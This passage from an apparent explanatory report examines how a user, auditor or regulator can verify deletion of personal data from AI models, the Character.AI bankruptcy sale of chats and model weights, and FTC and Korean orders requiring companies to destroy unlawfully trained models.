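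Other researchers are more hopeful. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that the law doesn't require a company to remove all of the data's influence, because anonymizing the data is enough. That is technically easier, but Mara's company would still have to use the same imperfect tests to prove that its model is anonymous. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) argues that unlearning could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act if researchers and policymakers first solve the open technical and legal questions, a position compatible with much of the criticism.

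Part of the criticism matters less for an erasure request, because Mara asked the company to erase her data, not to prevent every correct guess about her. Bogen and colleagues accept that suppressing outputs may be irrelevant if the problem is a lack of consent to training. Their best-efforts standard fits poorly with the GDPR's short list of exceptions to erasure, though a regulator could still consider a company's efforts when setting a fine.

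### What a user, an auditor and a regulator can obtain

Mara can obtain the least information. She can question the assistant and, under Article 15 of the GDPR, ask the company for a copy of the personal data it still holds about her. She can also ask which models the company changed, how it changed them and what the test results were, but she would have to take the answer largely on trust.

While a user still allows training, she can plant a marker by repeating an invented sentence in many chats. After the deletion, she can type the first half of the sentence and see whether the model completes it. If it does, the removal has probably failed, but if it doesn't, she learns little, because the model may never have memorized the sentence. A dishonest company can cheat on checks that use planted data, according to research cited by Sarmasarkar and colleagues.

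An auditor working with the company can compare the model before and after the removal. Gulati and Wunder measured how much the loss on each text rose between the two versions. After exact retraining, this separated deleted texts from kept ones with an AUC above 0.99. But if one text were deleted for every hundred kept, they estimate that between 37% and 79% of the texts their two best detectors flagged would be deleted ones. The auditor can also examine the model's internal numbers for leftover knowledge, as *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes.

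This kind of audit creates its own privacy risks. The company has to keep the old model until the audit ends, and an insider with both versions and a list of candidate texts could find out whose data the company deleted. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes giving auditors a clear signal of deletion while hiding it from ordinary users. None of the eleven existing methods it tested could provide such evidence while also forgetting the data well, preserving the model's abilities and resisting membership tests.

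Deletions can expose people whose data remains. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for certain tasks, someone who controls a few data points could reconstruct almost the whole dataset just by requesting deletions, even if the company retrains the model perfectly after each one.

A regulator depends less on the company's cooperation. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data-protection authorities can demand information and obtain access to personal data and the equipment that processes it. An authority could examine the logs, the training sets and both versions of shared model 5. It is less clear whether the authority could make the company train comparison models. If the company offered to retrain without Mara's messages, inspectors could check the training set beforehand and supervise the run, which would provide better evidence than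 any test of the finished weights.

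## Selling a companion service with its models and chats

If Mara's company runs out of money, a court may let it sell her chats, and the models trained on them, to pay its debts. Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, is trying to make such a sale. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, nine months after Kentucky sued it, and held an auction on December 1. As of December 5, the court had not yet decided whether to approve the auction's result.

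### What Character Technologies offered for sale

The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep running while a court supervises the sale of its property. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). He told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

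Disney offered $20 million for a permanent license to some of the company's technology. The license isn't exclusive, so the company can sell the same technology to someone else. KQED reports that the deal excludes users' data and chats.

The company offered the rest of the business separately. On November 14 it named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million and agreed to take over some liabilities. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, lists what the buyer would get:

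- the website and apps;
- all AI models and their weights;
- users' account information and chats;
- advertising and analytics data;
- the brand and nine patents.

The company is also offering its training datasets, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

Many of the people affected have probably stopped using the app. State attorneys general say there are more than 21.6 million US accounts, a figure that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces to Kentucky's complaint. But the app has only about 12 million monthly users worldwide. Even if all of them were Americans with one account each, more than nine million US accounts would be idle or already deleted.

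### How bankruptcy law treats a privacy policy

American bankruptcy law protects customers' data mainly by holding a company to its own privacy policy. Under section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code, the court looks at the policy in force on the day the company filed:

1. If the policy doesn't prohibit giving personal information to outsiders, this section adds no conditions to the sale.
2. If the policy does prohibit it, the company may still sell the data in a way that is consistent with the policy.
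3. If the sale would conflict with the policy, the case needs a consumer privacy ombudsman and a hearing. The court can then approve the sale after considering the circumstances, unless someone shows that it would break another law.

The ombudsman is an independent expert who reports to the court on the privacy policy, the sale's effects on customers' privacy, and possible alternatives, but can't block the sale. ArentFox Schiff's *23andMe and the Role of Privacy in Bankruptcy Law* quotes the rule, which makes the appointment compulsory only if the company disclosed a policy prohibiting the transfer of customers' data. A company that promised not to transfer its users' data therefore faces more scrutiny than one that always reserved the right to sell it.

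The law also defines personal information narrowly. *The Increasing Need for Consumer Privacy Ombudsmen* (Miller, 2025) lists names, home and email addresses, home phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card numbers. The full definition doesn't mention model weights, but it also covers other information linked to one of these if disclosing it would result in someone identifying or contacting the customer. Mara's remarks about her migraines might qualify while the company stores them under her email address. If it removed the address, they might not, even though the remaining details could still identify her.

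It covers only what people provide when they obtain a product or service mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It may therefore not cover an employee who uses an assistant through work, and it does not cover a company's data about its own staff. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that Google has offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data that it wants to use to train models.

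### Toysmart and 23andMe

Congress created the ombudsman in 2005, partly in response to the case of Toysmart, an online toy shop. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' information with a third party, but when it failed in 2000 it tried to sell its customer list. The Federal Trade Commission sued. Toysmart agreed in a settlement to sell the list only with the rest of the business, to a buyer in a related field that would follow the old privacy policy and ask customers before changing how it used their data.

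Toysmart never sold its customer list. In 2001 its majority owner, a Disney subsidiary, agreed to pay $50,000 to have the list destroyed. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes the conditions in Toysmart's FTC settlement as the template for later sales that would break a company's privacy policy.

The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, had told customers that their data might go to a buyer if it sold the business, so it argued that no ombudsman was needed. That argument had a basis in the law, according to *Data for Sale*, a commentary by the law firm White and Williams. The company had about 13 million customers, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, and more than 30 states and the District of Columbia initially objected to the sale.

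The case got an ombudsman anyway, the law professor Neil Richards, who recommended transferring customers' data only if they opted in. Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale in June 2025 without requiring customers to opt in. The buyer, a nonprofit headed by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and add some protections.

Midpage's *Chrome Holding Co*, a summary of the ruling, makes two points that matter for Character.AI. The relevant policy is the formal version in effect on the day of filing, and section 363(b)(1) does not broadly override state privacy laws. However, Walsh found that state rules on consent didn't prevent this transaction. Credit Slips' *The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?* (2025), a post on a bankruptcy-law blog, defends the decision, arguing that the ombudsman's restrictions might have served the public but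 Walsh had to apply the law Congress had written.

23andMe's customers could delete their accounts before the sale, and by June 2025 about 1.9 million had asked to. Deletion kept their stored data from the buyer but couldn't remove it from research 23andMe had already completed. A user who deletes her chats before an AI company is sold is in a similar position if the company has already trained a model on them.

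### Character.AI's policy and the ombudsman

The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, asked the court on October 27 for an ombudsman in the Character.AI case. It called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". In the policy, the company told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also reserved the right to transfer their information if someone bought the business. The company argued that the transfer provision permits the sale.

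According to the Trustee's filing, however, when a user asked whether a chatbot would share their conversation, it answered, "Not without your explicit permission". If the court followed Walsh's approach to 23andMe, it would look at the formal policy and not at such assurances. The assurances could still matter under state consumer-protection law, because a company can mislead customers through its product as well as through its legal documents.

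Smalley also reports that the company updated the policy on July 1, when it was already trying to sell its assets. The Trustee wanted to know what earlier versions had disclosed about a sale and how the company had told users about the changes. If only the policy in force on October 12 counts, the company can rely on terms that someone who abandoned an account in 2024 may never have seen.

At a hearing on October 30, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). By November 18, the court had ordered the appointment, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement for Oregon's attorney general. The US Trustee chose Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy expert, less than three weeks before the court was due to consider the sale. No report by Thomson was public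 as of December 5.

### The contract and the states' objection

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court their demands for any sale, including that the buyer honor users' existing opt-outs (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). Character.ai's draft contract left out all nine of the states' conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

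The contract signed on November 16 contained more about users, but little that would protect them later. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes three of its terms:

- Character Technologies makes promises to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but these promises lapse when the sale closes.
- The court's order must let the data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".
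- The order must also free the buyer from liability for users' interactions with the app before the sale.

The buyer has a strong reason to check the training records before closing. The seller's promise about consent could lapse before the buyer discovers that the company trained a model on chats it had no permission to use, and the seller might have little money left by then anyway. Users can't enforce the seller's promises, because the seller made them to the buyer.

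A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to this sale. Their filing, which Jones dates to November 20, concerns more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belong to people registered as minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the data includes sexual conversations and chats about self-harm and eating disorders, some with characters posing as therapists or doctors. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

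The states' main complaint is that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honor requests to opt out or delete data, and could sell the data again. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley in October that the old policy would bind a new buyer, and that the buyer would need users' consent to change its practices. But the later contract doesn't include that protection. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, also found that the contract neither requires the buyer to keep existing protections nor restricts how it can use the data.

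The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. According to Jones, they also asked it to exclude models trained on that data, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models. Duncan (2026) notes in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that they objected separately to Disney's license.

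Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. An app that loses money and users is worth less each month, so delay would reduce what creditors recover. But the company could keep running the app while someone checks the records, as long as it has the money. After a sale, the court would find it harder to require changes to the models.

### The auction and the company's reply

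Character Technologies tried to keep secret who was backing Smirks and Pangs, a bidder formed in Delaware one day before the company selected it. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on the condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

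Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character Technologies values the whole bid, including other consideration, at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won its license for $20 million. Immersive Holdings LLC can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails.

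Both sales still need the court's approval. The court moved the hearing from December 3 and 4 to December 7 and 8. Character Technologies expects to close the sales around December 31.

The company says this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running, and the data has to move so that users can still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not move. This is a real concession, because the states had described those accounts as part of the planned sale.

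The company's description is fair for active users. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years may want the new owner to have the chats, since the character would otherwise forget everything. A buyer that runs the app also has more reason to keep users' trust than a broker would. Selling the data together with the business counted in the seller's favor under the Toysmart conditions.

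But the buyer in those conditions also had to remain bound by the old privacy policy. In its announcement, the company describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to high privacy standards, which is much weaker than a term users or a regulator could enforce. The argument about uninterrupted access also doesn't apply to idle accounts. The company could ask former users whether to transfer their chats, and delete the chats of anyone who doesn't answer. The new owner would still have everything its active users need.

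### Whether excluding minors' accounts clears the models

Excluding the accounts of users under 18 from the sale keeps many children's conversations from the buyer's staff and from anyone who later steals the buyer's files. This is probably the most important protection, because a chat log contains whole conversations, while a model reproduces fragments at most. But the exclusion doesn't cover everything that came from minors.

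| Material from minors | Does it stay with the seller? |
|---|---|
| Chats in accounts registered to someone under 18 | Yes |
| Chats by minors who entered an adult age | Only if the company's age checks found them |
| Chats that a user wrote at 16 and kept after turning 18 | Not if the company goes by the user's present age |
| Copies of minors' chats in training datasets | Only if the company can trace and remove them |
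| Their influence on the models' weights | No |

About 19.5 million US accounts are registered to adults. If one in ten of them actually belonged to a minor, the buyer would receive about 1.95 million minors' accounts, almost as many as the company is holding back.

The weights are a separate problem because, according to Jones, the company states in its documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that in 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Training data from before that change is therefore more likely to contain minors' chats. Those chats could also still influence newer models built from older ones.

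Nobody has published tests of these models, so it is unknown how much influence remains. One child's influence may be too small to detect, as is probably true of one of Mara's messages in shared model 5. But accounts registered to minors make up about a tenth of the US total. If the company trained on their chats in roughly that proportion, those chats could have shaped how its characters flirt, comfort people or keep a conversation going, even if the model can't repeat any one child's words.

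Whether testing the models is enough depends on the objection to selling them. If the worry is that someone could extract a child's secrets, the company could answer it with good tests. If the objection is that the company would profit from chats it had no right to use, tests don't address it, because a model that has memorized nothing could still be worth more for having been trained on those chats. The company could address that objection by excluding the model from the sale, retraining it without the chats or giving up the profit.

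The company told its proposed buyer that it could identify, in material respects, where the transferred training data for each model came from and which consents applied. If that is true, Thomson could ask which models used chats from accounts registered to minors, and the court could require the company to retrain those models or leave them out of the sale.

This work would have to start before the sale closes, because both testing and unlearning require the original chats. After closing, the buyer would have the models without the minors' chats, and the seller would have the chats but perhaps no models or engineers. If the seller then deleted the chats, nobody could properly check what the models had retained. To prevent this, the court could have an independent expert keep a sealed copy of the chats for testing and delete it afterwards.

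Disney's license may raise the same issue. Leaving out users' data and chats is enough if Disney gets only software and patents, but any weights trained on chats would still carry some of the users' influence.

### When a memory product closes or changes owner

Most personal AI products that fail never go through bankruptcy court. In September 2025, for example, New Computer announced that it would shut down Dot, a companion app that remembered what users told it and drew on those details in its conversations. The company gave users until October 5 to download their data. An export preserves a record of the user's relationship with the chatbot, but not the chatbot itself. Users also can't tell from an export what the company will do with its own copies of their data, so anyone leaving should ask the company to delete those copies.

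In December 2025, Meta bought Limitless, which made a pendant that records and transcribes its wearer's conversations. Limitless stopped selling the pendant but promised existing customers at least another year of support, without subscription fees. To keep using the pendant, they had to accept new terms and a new privacy policy. They could also export or delete their data.

Limitless asked its customers to agree, which is more than the Character.AI contract requires. But they had to accept the new terms or lose the service they had bought the pendant for. Other people in the recordings had no choice. If Mara had worn a pendant during an argument with her brother, she could have accepted Meta's terms that covered a recording of his voice.

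### If someone buys Mara's company

If a buyer purchases the company's shares, the company remains the controller of Mara's data and its promises to her continue. A buyer that purchases only the assets becomes a new controller. Under the GDPR, it then needs its own legal ground for using her data and must normally tell her within a month where it got the data.

The company should hand over its settings history along with any training data. Mara's messages in set 12 don't show that she withdrew her permission, so a buyer that received the set without the history could train on them again by mistake. The assets in the Character.AI sale include records of users' consents, advertising opt-outs and age checks. Transferring these records is better for users than leaving them behind, provided the buyer has to act on them.

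Before the sale, Mara's company should also remove adapter 4417's contribution from merged model 2 and then delete the adapter. The sale contract could list shared model 5 as trained partly on messages whose author had withdrawn consent, and require the buyer to retire it by a fixed date. Unlike the promises in the Character.AI contract, that obligation should continue after closing, and Mara or a regulator should be able to enforce it.

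## When a regulator orders a model destroyed

If Mara's company trained another shared model on her messages after she withdrew her permission, a regulator could fine it and make it delete the messages, but the company would still have the model. Since 2019, regulators in the United States and South Korea have sometimes made companies destroy their models too.

### Why deleting the data may not be enough

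The main argument for destroying a model is that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces this idea to a dispute inside the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine left Google with a more valuable algorithm. Two months later the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data to target advertisements, to destroy any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from that data.

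Another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, compared this with making a company give up money it earned by deceiving customers, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021).

The remedy is also meant to deter. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that taking data is a rational strategy if the penalty costs less than a license. Suppose a license costs $5 million, and a company that takes the data instead has a one in four chance of being caught and fined $4 million. The expected fine is $1 million, which is less than the price of the license. If the regulator would also destroy a model worth $30 million, the expected cost rises to $8.5 million, which is more than the price of the license.

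Wilf-Townsend adds two practical advantages. Destroying the model stops it from revealing or inferring facts about people, and the regulator doesn't have to put a price on their loss of privacy.

### The Everalbum order

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. It used customers' photos to train face recognition, which let the app group photos by person, and also marketed the technology to businesses. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about their control over face recognition. It also alleged that the company had led users to believe it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but had kept the photos.

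Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final in May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set three deadlines:

| What Everalbum had to destroy | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings, lists of numbers computed from pictures of a face, unless the user expressly consented | 90 days |
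| Models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with Ever users' biometric information | 90 days |

Biometric information included photos of faces. Everalbum could keep a user's embedding if it obtained consent before the deadline, but the order contained no such exception for models. This makes sense because the company could sort the embeddings by user, while a model trained on everyone's faces was also influenced by the faces of those who refused.

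For each deadline, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the material. It had to submit another sworn report after one year. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff who agreed to talk. If another law required Everalbum to keep something, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, the company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Within 30 days of that requirement ending, it had to swear that it had destroyed that material too.

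The order didn't require an outside expert to inspect the servers or test the remaining models, so it relied heavily on Everalbum's own records and the threat of prosecution for a false statement.

### The WW and Kurbo order

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-management app to children as young as eight. The app collected names, email addresses and birth dates, and recorded children's food intake, activity and weight. The FTC alleged that the companies had broken the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires them to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13.

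A federal court approved the settlement on March 3, 2022. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*. They also had to destroy any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with personal information collected from children through the Kurbo program. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that they had 90 days to do this and confirm it in a sworn statement.

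The companies could ask parents afterwards for permission to keep the data itself. They had to tell the FTC how they had contacted parents and how many accounts this covered, and to confirm that they had destroyed the data of children whose parents hadn't consented, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

### Later FTC orders

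The FTC used similar wording in several later settlements, with some notable differences.

| Company and date | Data at issue | What the order required for models |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, June 2023 | Customers' home video recordings | Destruction, unless technically infeasible |
| Edmodo, June 2023 | Children's data from an education service | Destruction |
| Amazon (Alexa), July 2023 | Children's voice recordings | Existing models could stay; no use of deleted recordings in later training |
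| Rite Aid, February 2024 | Customers' faces | Destruction, and an instruction to third parties to do the same |
| X-Mode and Avast, 2024; Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, January 2025 | Location or browsing data | Destruction |
| General Motors and OnStar, January 2026 | Driving and location data | Deletion of data and derived data; the deletion clauses don't mention models |
| OkCupid and Match, March 2026 | Dating profiles | No deletion |

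The General Motors order also lets the company keep data it needs to improve or develop products. This exception is in the same clause of the FTC's *Decision and Order* that requires deletion.

The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that on the day the agency announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open.

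The OkCupid case still ended with a company deleting models. In 2014 OkCupid gave 3 million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company that used them to train face recognition. Clarifai was not a party to the settlement, and the FTC didn't accuse it of wrongdoing. In April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. It didn't answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It might have benefited from the models for up to twelve years.

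As of 2025, no company had challenged the FTC's power to order a model destroyed, according to Wilf-Townsend. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and didn't answer the FTC's complaint, and the later destruction orders came from settlements. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a section of the FTC Act that allows injunctions doesn't let the agency recover money for past conduct. Wilf-Townsend argues that the ruling shouldn't prevent deletion orders, because they control future use and involve no payment.

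### South Korea's order against Alipay

Like the FTC, South Korea's data-protection authority has ordered a company to destroy a model. In January 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025) ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store.

Alipay had built the model with data from Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on about 16 million users in three transfers, including their account balances and number of recent payments. From June 2019 to May 2024 it sent data every day, eventually covering about 40 million people. Many of them used Android phones and did not need a score from Apple.

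PIPC found that Kakao Pay had not obtained valid consent for these transfers and fined it 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million). It fined Apple about 2.4 billion won for failing to tell users about Alipay's role. PIPC justified the order against Alipay as a way to address the root cause of the violations. Its announcement gives no deadline for destroying the model and no procedure for proving it was destroyed.

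Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court on June 11, 2026. According to *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026), the court held that users' consent to identity checks and billing did not cover sending their data abroad or calculating the scores. Kakao Pay was reportedly considering an appeal. The judgment didn't concern the order against Alipay. It is unclear from PIPC's announcement and the reports of the lawsuit whether Alipay has destroyed the model.

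The EDPB accepts that European authorities may order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model, but IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* notes that they had so far concentrated on the underlying data. For example, Garante privacy's published orders on Replika took no action against the model.

### Adapters, shared models and large base models

If an order like Everalbum's covered all of Mara's messages, it would apply to any model trained on them, however small her share of the training data, but the consequences would differ greatly between models. The last row of the table is a hypothetical case in which a developer also included her messages in the 13 trillion tokens used to pretrain a model, the reported figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. Her 120,000 words come to roughly 160,000 tokens.

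| Model | Mara's share of its training data | What the company would lose | Who else would be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 4417 | All of it | One 8-megabyte file | Nobody |
| Shared model 5 | About 1 in 11,500 messages | 23 days of training | Everyone who uses the assistant, until a replacement is ready |
| Large base model | About 1 in 80 million tokens | Its most expensive asset | Everyone who uses a product built on it |

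The order would require the company to do little more with the adapter than Mara could request herself. The company would also have to destroy merged model 2, which it developed partly from her messages.

The company could replace shared model 5 by retraining. Destroying a base model would be far worse, partly because a LoRA adapter works only with the weights it was trained on. The other 10,000 users would lose their personal adapters because of data in the base model.

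An order's exact wording could determine whether it covers a distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers. Cambridge Analytica had to destroy work that "originated" even partly from the data, which seems to include distilled models. Everalbum's order covered models developed "using" the data. A company might argue that its distilled model was developed using only the first model's answers, although the FTC could reply that this reading would make the order easy to evade.

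A regulator would usually act against a practice that affected many people, so Mara's share is probably the wrong figure to use. If the company had ignored the withdrawals of 500 of its 10,001 users, and those users wrote as much as everyone else, about 5% of set 12 would be unlawful.

### Is destroying the whole model proportionate?

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data is enough to require destroying the whole model. He accepts that this was arguably reasonable in the early cases, where Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had built specialized tools that depended heavily on the data in question. But the unlawful data used to train a large language model may have contributed almost nothing to the model's value or to any harm. Courts that make wrongdoers give up profits normally require a link between the profit and the wrong, which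 the FTC's wording does not.

He also worries about private lawsuits. If a court could order a company's most valuable model destroyed over one unlawful document, a plaintiff with a small claim could demand a very large settlement.

He therefore proposes that courts consider how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. Even if that share is small, a court might be justified in ordering deletion after weighing how culpable the company was, how much each side and the public would suffer, and whether a milder remedy would work. The law professor Margot Kaminski, reviewing his article for Jotwell, objects that this brings back the valuation problem that model deletion had helped to avoid.

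Measuring the data's value is especially difficult when many people each contributed a little. Removing one user's messages would hardly affect how well shared model 5 works, but removing every user's messages would leave nothing to fine-tune it on. A fair test would have to remove all the unlawful data at once.

Christina Lee raises a different objection in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. As Kaminski summarizes it, the company that broke the law may not be the one that suffers. If a travel agency built its chatbot on shared model 5, an order against Mara's company could shut down the agency's service too. Lee distinguishes orders about unlawful training data from orders like Rite Aid's, which also responded to harm the system caused in use. She compares this second kind to product recalls, which often start with a warning or a repair.

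The supporters' best answer is that sparing large models would let a company protect itself by mixing doubtful data into its most expensive model, where destruction would always look excessive. This is a good reason for a severe penalty, but that penalty could be a large fine. The case for destruction is strongest when the model keeps causing harm, or when the company knew it had no right to the data and could replace the model at reasonable cost. Mara's company could retrain shared model 5 in 23 days, so if it had knowingly ignored hundreds of withdrawals, an order to replace the model would hardly be disproportionate.

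### Less drastic remedies

A regulator could let the company keep running a model until a fixed date while it trains a replacement. Other proposals are narrower:

- **Removing one part.** Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), in *AI Model Disgorgement*, point out that a company that trained separate models on separate shards of data, as in SISA, can simply drop the affected one.
- **A temporary ban.** *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) suggests banning use of a model for as long as lawful development would have taken. For shared model 5, that would mean at least 23 days, plus the time needed to obtain permission.
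- **Payment for continued use.** The same paper suggests an ongoing royalty and would reserve destruction for exceptional cases. If shared model 5 earned $10 million a year and the company paid out all of it in proportion to messages, Mara would get about $870.
- **Unlearning or filtering.** Wilf-Townsend counts both among the alternatives a court should consider. A regulator would have to accept the weaknesses of current unlearning tests.

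The proposals for a temporary ban and a royalty come from copyright, where the owner may be willing to sell a license. A royalty is a poor fit for Mara's case because she withdrew her permission, and a payment would let the company continue without her permission.

### What an individual can obtain

An FTC order is an agreement or judgment between the agency and a company. Mara could complain to the FTC, but she couldn't make it act or seek such an order under the FTC Act herself. Some legal scholars have proposed giving individuals a right to model deletion, but Wilf-Townsend reported in 2025 that no law had granted one.

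The FTC's orders also have a different basis from the GDPR's right to erasure. Everalbum had to destroy its models because of how it had trained them, whether or not anyone could recover a face from the weights. Mara's right under Article 17 covers only personal data about her, so she may have no claim to the erasure of shared model 5. A regulator could still impose a penalty for the training.

Private plaintiffs can ask for destruction in some lawsuits. The New York Times wants the court to order OpenAI to destroy models that incorporate Times articles, under a section of the Copyright Act that allows such orders but doesn't require them. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, the states cited the Everalbum and Kurbo orders to argue for excluding models from the sale.

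None of the orders described here came from one person's demand to be removed from shared weights, and none gave an individual that remedy, though someone may have obtained it in a confidential settlement. Deleting a separate personal adapter is much easier because the company can do it without changing anyone else's model.
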